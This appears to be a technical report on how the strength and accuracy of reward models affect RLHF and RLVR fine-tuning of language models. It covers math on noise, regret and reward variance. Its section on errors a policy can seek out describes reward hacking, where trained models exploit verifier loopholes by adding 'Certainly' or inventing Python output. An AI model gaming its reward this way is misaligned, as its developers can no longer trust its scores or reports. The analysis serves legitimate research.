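# How the strength of a reward model affects the fine-tuning of language models, and when a weak one is enough

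## How a reward model guides fine-tuning, and what makes one strong or weak

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers use reward models to fine-tune language models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as summarizing an article or giving advice. Human judges could rate those responses, but not fast enough to keep up with training. So developers collect a limited number of comparisons between responses, made by humans or AI, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human ratings. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the policy, and the version before reward-guided training begins is the starting policy. The starting policy has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in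 which a model learns to imitate example responses.

The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger reward model produces a better policy, and on whether a small or error-prone one holds the policy back. The answer affects how much compute training needs, because the reward model runs at every step. *HetRL* (2025), a paper on scheduling this kind of training across mixed hardware, divides one step of the classic algorithm, PPO, into six tasks. First, the policy generates responses. Three networks then process them: the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, and a "critic" that predicts how much reward is still to come. Finally, training updates the weights of the policy and the critic.

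*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the memory for PPO at about 40 bytes per policy parameter when all four networks are the same size. The policy and the critic, which are trained, take 18 bytes each, and the frozen reward and reference models take 2 each. With 7 billion parameters per network, the total is about 280 GB, compared with 126 GB for plain SFT. The reward model uses only 14 GB of that total. Its running time is also modest at that size. In measurements from *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a median PPO step took 582 seconds, including 181 for generation and 38 for one pass of the critic over the responses. A separate reward model the same size as the critic would take about as long per pass.

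If the reward model were ten times the size of the policy, a scoring pass would take roughly ten times as long as it would at equal size, and twice as long as generation. Developers often initialize the critic from the reward model, so a large reward model can also mean training a large critic. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) initialized their critic this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. They used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, found that reward models that write out a judgment before giving a verdict usually need far more compute per call than those that return only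 a score.

### From comparisons to a score

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt x, a response y⁺ that the judge preferred, and a response y⁻ that lost. The usual model of such choices, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each response a hidden score r and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

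Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points 88 percent. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the network ranks it correctly by one point, and 1.31 if the network ranks it wrongly by one point. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard way to build a reward model is to attach a small linear layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. The developer usually trains it for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. The alternative is to prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge. This requires no preference data, but Lambert notes that such judges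 tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests of reward modeling.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. Two responses to different prompts can therefore both score 3 and differ in quality.

The labels also limit how accurate a reward model can appear. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Their reward models agreed with the labelers who supplied the training data on 72.4 percent of comparisons, and with other labelers on 69.6 percent. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time, so much of the models' apparent error may be disagreement among people.

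### Four ways to use the scores

**Policy-gradient training** samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes the well-scored ones more likely and the badly scored ones less likely. With nothing to hold it back, the policy would drift toward whatever the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

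Here E is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy π produces. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses. The objective has an exact solution:

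π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If one response scores a point above another, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between them by e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 0.25. An error in the scores enters the policy through the same exponential, so β also decides how much harm a given error can do.

Actual training approaches this solution through many small updates. Each update weights a sampled response by its *advantage*, meaning how much better it scored than expected, and the main algorithms differ chiefly in where the expectation comes from:

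- PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses the critic's prediction, token by token. It also cuts off updates that would change a token's probability too much at once.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the average of the others, so it needs no critic.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also samples a group. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this does away with a critic typically as large as the policy.

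Some PPO pipelines use the same normalization. For example, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) rescales the scores within each prompt's group of responses before passing them to any training algorithm. Comparing responses within a group discards the absolute level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine anyway.

**Best-of-N** does not train the policy. The starting policy produces N responses, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. This makes it a fairly direct test of a reward model, and Hou and colleagues use it to evaluate theirs. Researchers often use the formula log N − (N−1)/N to state how far best-of-N moves from the starting policy, which gives 1.8 for N = 16. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound on the KL divergence, and *Theoretical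 guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the bound can be very loose. If a policy has only two possible responses, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. Comparisons of best-of-N with trained policies "at equal KL" deserve some caution because they depend on this formula.

**Fine-tuning on top-scored samples**, also known as rejection sampling, starts the same way but then trains the policy on the highest-scoring responses with the ordinary SFT loss. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. The developer can keep the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, keeping the top five overall takes two responses from one prompt and none from another. Selecting within each prompt is the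 safer default, because selecting overall relies on comparing scores across prompts, which the reward model does not learn to do from preference pairs.

**Labeling pairs for DPO** uses the reward model before training instead of during it. Direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, turns the exact solution above around and expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Inserted into the Bradley-Terry formula, the Z(x) terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

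loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

DPO needs no separate reward model when humans have labeled which response in each pair is better. But according to Lambert, most of the popular preference datasets now carry labels from a strong language model, and some variants of DPO use a reward model to label fresh pairs from the policy during training. With a fixed dataset, the model that judges the pairs runs over the data only once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) accordingly finds DPO's computational profile much closer to SFT's than to PPO's, and a developer may well be able to use a very large judge that would be too expensive in a PPO loop.

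These methods use different information from the scores. Policy-gradient training uses the size of the gaps between the scores of all the sampled responses, while best-of-N and rejection sampling depend on which response scores highest. A DPO label records only the order of two responses. A reward model can therefore be too weak for one method but good enough for another.

### What "strong" can mean

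The simplest measure of strength is the number of parameters, and size helps when the training data is held fixed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. On JudgeBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, the versions with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (all built on the Qwen3 language models) scored 68.8, 72.1, 74.9 and 76.2. The developers expected 70-billion-parameter models to do better but left them out because of the cost.

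But data can matter more than size. The smallest of those models beat an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, which scored 61.5. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on user feedback from real conversations, and its versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters outscored 70-billion-parameter models. In *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025), models with 400 million parameters rivaled ones more than 175 times larger on reasoning and safety, though they still had difficulty judging conversation. The advantage of good data may also be limited to certain domains. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) recommends trained reward models such as Skywork's where their domain matches the task, and a prompting method where the domain keeps shifting. All of these are benchmark results, and none measures a policy trained with the reward model.

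Ranking accuracy is a more direct measure. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the *ground-truth reward*, the quality we actually want. It depends on which pairs are tested. Benchmarks contain *off-policy* responses, which come from other models, while training applies the reward model to *on-policy* responses, which the policy itself produces. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead if the two differ much. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Their spread over the responses a policy is likely to give, called the *reward variance*, affects how fast the policy learns.

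A reward model can also be strong in that it resists exploitation. Training for high scores leads the policy to responses that the reward model overrates, even when such responses are too rare to show up in a benchmark. The score that training maximizes, the *proxy reward*, may then keep rising while the ground-truth reward falls, which researchers call *over-optimization*. Low accuracy makes this more likely, but accuracy is an average over pairs of responses, so it is a poor measure of the few extreme errors that a policy might exploit.

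In this report, a reward model is "weak" if it is smaller, less accurate or trained on less data than the model it is compared with. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters is weak compared with one that has 70 billion, but strong compared with one that has 400 million.

### Three baselines to beat

Whether a weak reward model is enough also depends on what the fine-tuned model has to beat. The easiest baseline to beat is a good SFT model, often the starting policy itself. InstructGPT, trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, won 73.4 percent of comparisons against a 175-billion-parameter SFT model. That baseline was not entirely independent of the reward model, since Ouyang and colleagues had used reward-model scores to choose the SFT checkpoint.

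Comparison with a DPO model is a harder test, because that model has learned from the same preference pairs. Beating it shows that a separate reward model is worth training. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert interprets later comparisons as putting reinforcement learning slightly ahead. That margin is small enough that a modestly weaker reward model could plausibly reverse the result.

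The most demanding baseline is a policy trained the same way with a stronger judge. This comparison shows how much the judge's extra size or accuracy improves the policy, and a weak reward model could fail it after passing both of the other tests.

### Four responses and two mistakes

A small example shows how reward models of equal accuracy can differ. Suppose a policy gives four equally likely responses to a prompt, with true scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, 1.12, which gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. *OR Else* (2026) points out that these values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four would change 1.34 and 0.45 to 1.16 and 0.39. RLOO would assign 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, which are in the same proportions.

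Suppose one faulty reward model swaps the scores of the middle two responses and another swaps the scores of the top two. Each ranks five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83 percent. The last two columns of the table give the average true score of the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective, first with a strong penalty and then with a weak one.

| Reward model | Advantages, best response to worst | Pairs in the right order | True score, β = 1 | True score, β = 0.25 |
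|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 6 of 6 | 1.49 | 1.98 |
| Middle two exchanged | 1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34 | 5 of 6 | 1.34 | 1.96 |
| Top two exchanged | 0.45, 1.34, −0.45, −1.34 | 5 of 6 | 1.09 | 1.02 |

If the policy can adjust each response's probability separately, the two mistakes do equal harm at the start of training. Under either faulty model, the first small update raises the average true score 80 percent as much as correct scores would. As training continues, the model that swaps the top two responses does more harm, because it scores the second-best response highest and the policy ends up giving that response almost every time. Best-of-four sampling makes the same error immediately, returning the response worth 1, whereas with the other faulty model it returns the one worth 2.

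Under the top-two exchange, loosening the penalty from β = 1 to β = 0.25 also raises the proxy reward from 1.49 to 1.98 but lowers the true score from 1.09 to 1.02, a very mild case of over-optimization. The true score is still about twice the starting policy's average of 0.5. Training with either faulty reward model improves on the starting policy, but only the model that errs in the middle gives results close to those from training on correct scores.

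## Theory: why a reward with errors can still improve a model

Optimizing against a faulty reward model can improve on the starting policy under fairly general conditions, beyond the example with four responses. For best-of-N, policy-gradient training and KL-penalized optimization, a short calculation shows what fraction of the benefit remains at a given level of error. Each calculation assumes something about where the errors fall, and weak reward models become dangerous when that assumption does not hold.

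### Choosing between two responses

Suppose the policy produces two responses whose true quality differs by d, and the reward model prefers the better one with probability a. A random choice yields, on average, the quality of the worse response plus d/2. The reward model's choice yields the quality of the worse response plus a·d. The difference is (a − ½)d. If a is the same for all pairs and the average gap is D, then:

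gain over a random choice = (2a − 1) · D/2

A reward model helps if its accuracy is above 50 percent. The gain is 0.1D at 60 percent accuracy, 0.3D at 80 percent, and 0.5D at 100 percent.

This assumes that errors do not depend on the size of the gap. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 0.2 and half have a gap of 1.8, so that D = 1. A reward model that guesses on the close pairs and ranks 70 percent of the wide ones correctly has 60 percent accuracy overall, and it gains 0.18 instead of 0.1. Another reward model, with 90 percent accuracy on the close pairs and 30 percent on the wide ones, also averages 60 percent, but its choices are worse than random by 0.14.

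Close pairs are usually harder to rank, so the simple formula is somewhat pessimistic. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) analyzes a reward model whose score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Under that assumption, accuracy a implies a correlation of ρ = sin(π(a − ½)) between score and quality, and choosing by score achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from choosing perfectly.

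| Accuracy | Gain if errors ignore the gap | Gain with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10D | 0.15D |
| 70% | 0.20D | 0.29D |
| 80% | 0.30D | 0.40D |
| 90% | 0.40D | 0.48D |
| 100% | 0.50D | 0.50D |

The share of the possible gain that a reward model captures, ρ, is the same for best-of-N with any N. If the noise is normally distributed, a reward model with 80 percent accuracy captures 81 percent of the possible gain whether it chooses among 2 responses or 2,000, and drawing more samples never makes the result worse on average. Real reward models do not always perform this well, as Wen and colleagues' own experiments showed.

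### Right-or-wrong rewards with random mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often use a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects each answer. Training on its verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Let the true reward r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability p (a false positive) and rejects a right one with probability q (a false negative). A wrong answer then earns p on average and a right answer earns 1 − q, so:

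expected reward = p + (1 − p − q) · r

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability p = 0.2 and rejects right answers with probability q = 0.3. Wrong answers then receive an average reward of 0.2 and right answers 0.7. The gap of 0.5 is half what a perfect verifier would give, but it still favors right answers. Policy-gradient training compares responses with one another, so the constant p has no effect on the average update, which is the correct update multiplied by 1 − p − q, or 0.5. When p + q = 1, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the policy learns nothing from it. When p + q is greater than 1, the reward favors wrong answers. For example, if p and q are both 0.6, right answers receive 0.4 on average and wrong ones 0.6. If both error rates equal 1 − a, the multiplier becomes 2a − 1, the same factor as in the choice between two responses.

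The weaker signal requires more samples. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many. In general, the number of samples needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − p − q)², which reaches 100 when p + q = 0.9.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, proved a bound of this form, adapting a method from supervised learning with mislabeled data. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix, which lists the probability that each true reward turns into each observed one. They replace the observed reward with a corrected one, (observed − p)/(1 − p − q). In the example above, an acceptance counts as 1.6 and a rejection as −0.4, which average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With corrected rewards, Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value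 of each action, still converges to the optimal policy. For a variant that learns in phases, the bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of order 1/(1 − p − q)². The variance of the corrected reward grows without limit as p + q approaches 1, so the method fails there too. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards, including errors that change which policy is optimal.

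Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They point out that ordinary GRPO cancels the correction. Subtracting the group average removes p, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes 1 − p − q, so corrected and uncorrected rewards give practically the same update. Their version therefore omits the division by the standard deviation. They also propose a second correction that requires only the false-negative rate, which is often easier to estimate. It weights accepted answers by q and rejected answers by q − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. The average weight is then zero for right answers and −0.5 for wrong answers.

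An analysis of whole training runs comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. Let w be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, η the learning rate, J = 1 − p − q, and σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. In their simplified model of GRPO with two kinds of answer, right and wrong, w changes over time as follows:

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

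As long as J is positive, w falls toward zero, and noise in the verifier affects only how fast the model learns. Their programming experiments with artificial noise showed the predicted reversal at J = 0.

The delay can still be long, particularly near the end of training. With a perfect verifier, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², but with false negatives it shrinks only as 1/t. Once nearly all answers are right, most of the variation in reward within a group comes from right answers being rejected at random, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer amplifies the remaining signal. False positives alone don't change the 1/t² rate. No verifier can help if the policy never produces a right answer, because training then has nothing to reinforce.

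All of these results assume that the chance of an error depends only on the response's true reward. Cai and colleagues also explicitly assume that, among answers that are equally right or wrong, the verifier's mistakes are independent of which answers the policy produces.

### The KL-penalized optimum

The exact solution given earlier, in which exp(score/β) multiplies each starting probability, shows how much a scoring error changes the policy. In a simple example, two responses start out equally likely, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Correct scores multiply the odds in favor of the better response by e², or about 7.4, so the policy gives it 88 percent of the time. If the reward model overrates the worse response by 0.5, the factor falls to e and the policy gives the better response 73 percent of the time. With an error of 1.5, the worse response scores higher, and the policy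 gives the better one only 27 percent of the time.

The starting policy gave the better response 50 percent of the time, so the smaller error still leaves most of the improvement. Training does harm only if the reward model overrates the worse response by more than the true gap of 1. A weaker penalty increases both the benefit of good scores and the harm of bad ones. At β = 0.25, the trained policy gives the better response 88 percent of the time with the smaller error and 12 percent with the larger one.

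A similar condition applies when there are many responses. As optimization strength, measured by 1/β, increases, the average ground-truth reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy reward and the ground-truth reward. At the start, a flawed reward model therefore helps if its scores correlate positively with true quality *over the policy's own responses*. But the covariance changes as the policy does, and over-optimization begins when it falls below zero. In the earlier example where the reward model swapped the top two scores, the covariance is 1.0 under the starting policy. By β = 0.25, the policy gives almost only those two responses, and the covariance is about −0.02.

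Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, reach a related conclusion using a measure of error that depends on the strength of optimization. Under very light optimization, it equals the mean squared error over the starting policy's responses, and as optimization strengthens, it approaches the largest squared error on any single response. So the further a policy moves from its starting point, the more the reward model's worst error matters relative to its average error.

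These calculations assume that training reaches the exact optimum and that the policy can adjust each response's probability separately. A real network shares its weights across responses, so rewarding one response also changes the probability of others.

### Errors that a policy can seek out

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random noise from systematic error. With random noise, the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, so the error rates stay constant during training. Systematic errors depend on the prompt and the response, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them, which changes the error rates.

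An ordinary reward model always gives the same response the same score, so its errors are systematic by this definition. These errors may still act much like random noise if the overrated responses have nothing in common that the policy could learn. But if those responses share a format or a stock phrase, the policy can learn to use it.

Suppose a policy answers a hard prompt correctly 0.1 percent of the time, a verifier accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones, and β is 0.1.

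| | Random mistakes | Systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier accepts by mistake | Any wrong answer, 1% of the time | The same 1% of wrong answers, every time |
| Right answers before training | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Right answers at the optimum | 95% | 9% |
| Wrong answers accepted at the optimum | 1% | Over 99% |

In the random case, every wrong answer has an expected reward of 0.01, while a right answer gets 1. In the systematic case, some wrong answers also get 1. These wrong answers are ten times as common as right answers at the start, and optimization preserves that ratio. The verifier's J is 0.99 before training in both cases, but it falls to near zero in the systematic case.

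Even with systematic errors in the verifier, this policy goes from 0.1 percent right answers to 9 percent. On an easier prompt, where the policy starts with 20 percent right answers, the same kind of verifier could raise that share above 95 percent. A systematic loophole therefore does the most damage when right answers are rare compared with the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Such loopholes exist in practice. Cai and colleagues cite measurements in which language models acting as verifiers accepted between 35 and 66.8 percent of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. When errors depend on such cues, the policy update gains an extra term, the covariance between the verifier's mistakes and the direction in which each response pushes the policy. The correction for fixed error rates does not remove this term. Cai and colleagues recommend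 combining the correction with a more robust verifier if superficial features predict the verdicts well.

Egashira and colleagues built specific faults into a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with this checker and compared the results with training on correct rewards. Systematic false negatives only delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally.

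Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, almost every response earned a reward by about step 50. Because rewards then differed little between responses, learning stalled below the level reached with correct rewards. In other runs, the checker accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound reasoning, and their accuracy leveled off below the best result. When it was "python", they began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

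The code-writing habit displaced the arithmetic that produced right answers. This kind of collapse requires a network in which learning one behavior interferes with another. It could not occur at the KL-penalized optimum in the table, where right answers always receive the largest possible boost.

The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer could cause collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, led only to a plateau. The task was simple and the researchers designed the faults, so the experiments do not show how often ordinary verifiers cause collapse.

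Some evidence suggests that naturally occurring faults can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with software tests that sometimes accepted wrong programs. In three model families, training did not make those wrong programs more common. The false positives were concentrated in a few tasks, so repairing the tests for the worst 18 of 250 would remove about half of them. However, the three families earned rewards for the same wrong outputs where their errors overlapped, so switching to another policy may not avoid such a fault.

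### Low average error and high regret

Theorists measure the harm from errors in a reward model as *regret*, the difference in ground-truth reward between the best available policy and the one that training on the proxy produces. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently small error on the data used to train or test a reward model guarantees small regret. But for any fixed error level, however small, some data distributions allow a reward model to meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. They call this an *error-regret mismatch*, and show that similar problems persist when training penalizes departures from the starting policy.

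A test set weights each error by how often that kind of response appears in the data. If a reward model overrates one response in a million by 10 points, the error adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error, yet a policy trained to maximize the score may give that response almost every time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put numbers on the problem. They measure the reward model's error ε as the root mean squared error over the starting policy's responses. Their second quantity, *coverage*, describes how rare the desired responses are under the starting policy. If the target is a single response with a starting probability of 1 percent, the coverage coefficient C is 100. For any method that selects responses using the reward model, they prove that some combination of true reward and reward model satisfies:

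regret ≥ ¼ · √C · ε

If C = 100 and the reward model's error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret is at least 0.25. C is lower when the starting policy produces good responses more often, which reduces the risk from the same reward model.

Best-of-N can also amplify the reward model's errors as N grows. It returns any given response at most N times as often as the starting policy does, so the mean squared error over the returned responses is at most N times the original. The typical error can therefore grow by a factor of up to √N. An error of 0.1 could become 0.2 with 4 samples and 1.0, the entire scale, with 100. Huang and colleagues prove that regret does grow roughly this fast in some cases. But more samples also make it more likely that the candidates include a good response, so the best N is neither very small nor very large. With best-of-2, the typical error can grow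 by at most 41 percent, which helps explain why a weak reward model is relatively safe there.

A KL penalty limits the average distance from the starting policy but permits large increases in the probability of a few responses. Moving 1 percent of the policy's output to a response that started with a probability of one in a million adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the reward model overrates that response by 1,000 points, the average proxy reward rises by about 10, while the other 99 percent of the output is no better than before.

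Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, so that large ones quickly become rare, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit in their theoretical model. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no gain in true quality. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but this doesn't guarantee that others do. Huang and colleagues recommend a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence. With this penalty, a response's probability grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially, and the worst-case regret is the best possible up to a constant factor.

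These regret bounds describe worst cases, and training may stop well before it finds the responses that cause them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy-gradient training over a limited time, for a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. If the reward model misjudges only responses that are sufficiently improbable at the start, the trained policy stays close to the one that correct rewards would produce. The starting probability that the proof allows for these responses shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Errors in scoring bad responses are also mostly harmless if the scores stay below the policy's initial average reward, since training does not generally make such responses more likely.

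Some errors even speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, training on the correct rewards first concentrates the policy on that response, and progress can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 moves the policy directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best response becomes rarer, although the time saved also depends on how similarly the network represents the two responses.

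## Theory: why ranking accuracy alone does not decide how well a model learns

Regret bounds describe where training may end up if a policy exploits a reward model's worst errors. Developers usually stop after a few passes over the prompts, so the result also depends on how fast the policy improves before then. Ranking accuracy predicts that speed poorly because it measures neither the gaps between scores nor how often the policy gives each response.

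### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues define the reward variance for a prompt x as follows:

reward variance = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²]

Here y is a response sampled from the policy, and r̄(x) is the policy's average score on prompt x. The variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Responses that the policy almost never gives have little effect on the variance. A reward model can therefore separate excellent answers from terrible ones and still have a low reward variance for a policy that produces neither.

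In the earlier example, four equally likely responses scored 2, 1, 0 and −1, which gives a variance of 1.25. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 rank the responses identically, but their variance is 10,000 times smaller. Because variance depends on scale, Razin and colleagues first normalize each reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 across responses to many prompts. On that scale, the average reward variance is roughly the share of the total variation in scores that occurs between responses to the same prompt. The policy learns nothing from the rest, which is variation between prompts.

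Low variance slows training because it makes the gradient small. In the simplest kind of policy, called *tabular*, each response has its own adjustable number, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Exact policy-gradient training without a KL penalty changes each logit at this rate:

push on response y = π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

If all the likely responses score close to the average, the push on every response is close to zero, so small changes to the starting policy barely affect the average score. The average score rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squared pushes, which cannot exceed the reward variance.

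A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it does not, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. For language models that generate text token by token, they obtain a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount:

time ≥ C / V^(1/3)

Time here is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, and V is the starting policy's average reward variance over the training prompts. C depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. For tabular policies, the exponent is 1/2 instead of 1/3, so the same drop in V makes the minimum time about 32 times longer.

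The bound applies to both the proxy and the ground-truth reward, because a policy that hardly changes cannot improve much by any measure. Low variance implies slow learning, but high variance does not guarantee that the policy will learn quickly or learn the right thing. In principle, the network could also become more sensitive to its weights during training, which would offset some of the delay.

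### An accurate reward model can lead to slow learning

Reward variance and accuracy can vary independently. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks every response correctly but keeps all its scores within an interval of width 1/T. With this reward model, the training time needed to reach a given gain grows at least in proportion to T, which can be arbitrarily large.

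The other reward model gives one good response a score of 1 and all the others low scores, and it ranks those others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2 percent. Yet training with it achieves the same gain in a time of order 1/p, where p is the good response's starting probability.

The table shows the effect in the four-response example. It gives the initial rate at which a tabular policy's true score improves, relative to the rate under the accurate reward model in the same column.

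| Reward model | Scores for responses worth 2, 1, 0 and −1 | Pairs in the right order | Initial improvement, raw scores | Initial improvement, scores divided by their standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, small gaps | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Inaccurate, large gaps | 1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 of 6 | 23 | 0.65 |

With raw scores, the reward model with 50 percent accuracy improves the policy 23 times as fast. It works because it scores the best response far above the rest, and its three mistakes are all in how it orders the others. A different reward model with the same accuracy could rank the worst response first and make the policy worse.

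Accuracy does not distinguish these two cases because it averages over all pairs. The full theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels, so at nearly every level some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow. In Razin and colleagues' training runs, a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the policy more slowly than several far less accurate ones.

### Different policies need different reward models

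Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and a policy produces A 20 percent of the time and B 0.01 percent of the time. A reward model that gives A a score of 1 and every other response −1 has a variance of 0.64 for this policy. If it gives the 1 to B instead, the variance is 0.0004. For a policy that often produces B and rarely produces A, the second reward model would have the higher variance.

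Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that each of two reward models can be much better than the other for some starting policies. All the policies in the proof start with the same average true reward, so the result does not depend on some policies being better than others. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score cannot capture how the better choice changes with the starting policy.

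The same reasoning applies to a perfect checker that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. Its reward variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. The variance is 0.25 for a policy that is right half the time and about 0.01 for one that is right 1 percent of the time. The weaker policy learns much more slowly, even though the checker is equally accurate for both.

### Does GRPO's normalization remove the problem?

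GRPO divides the scores in each group of responses by their standard deviation, so even a small gap between scores can produce a large advantage. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, considers eight responses, seven with equal scores and one with a slightly higher score. The higher-scoring response receives an advantage of 2.47 however small the gap is, unless the gap is so small that the tiny constant many implementations add to the standard deviation matters.

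After division, the speed of improvement depends on the correlation between the scores and true quality. The last column of the table above shows that the accurate reward model then improves the policy about 1.5 times as fast as the inaccurate one. The objection is therefore correct when the scores are accurate but the gaps between them are small.

Razin and colleagues made their accurate, low-variance reward model by multiplying the ground-truth reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. GRPO would largely undo this scaling because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but they trained with RLOO, which does not.

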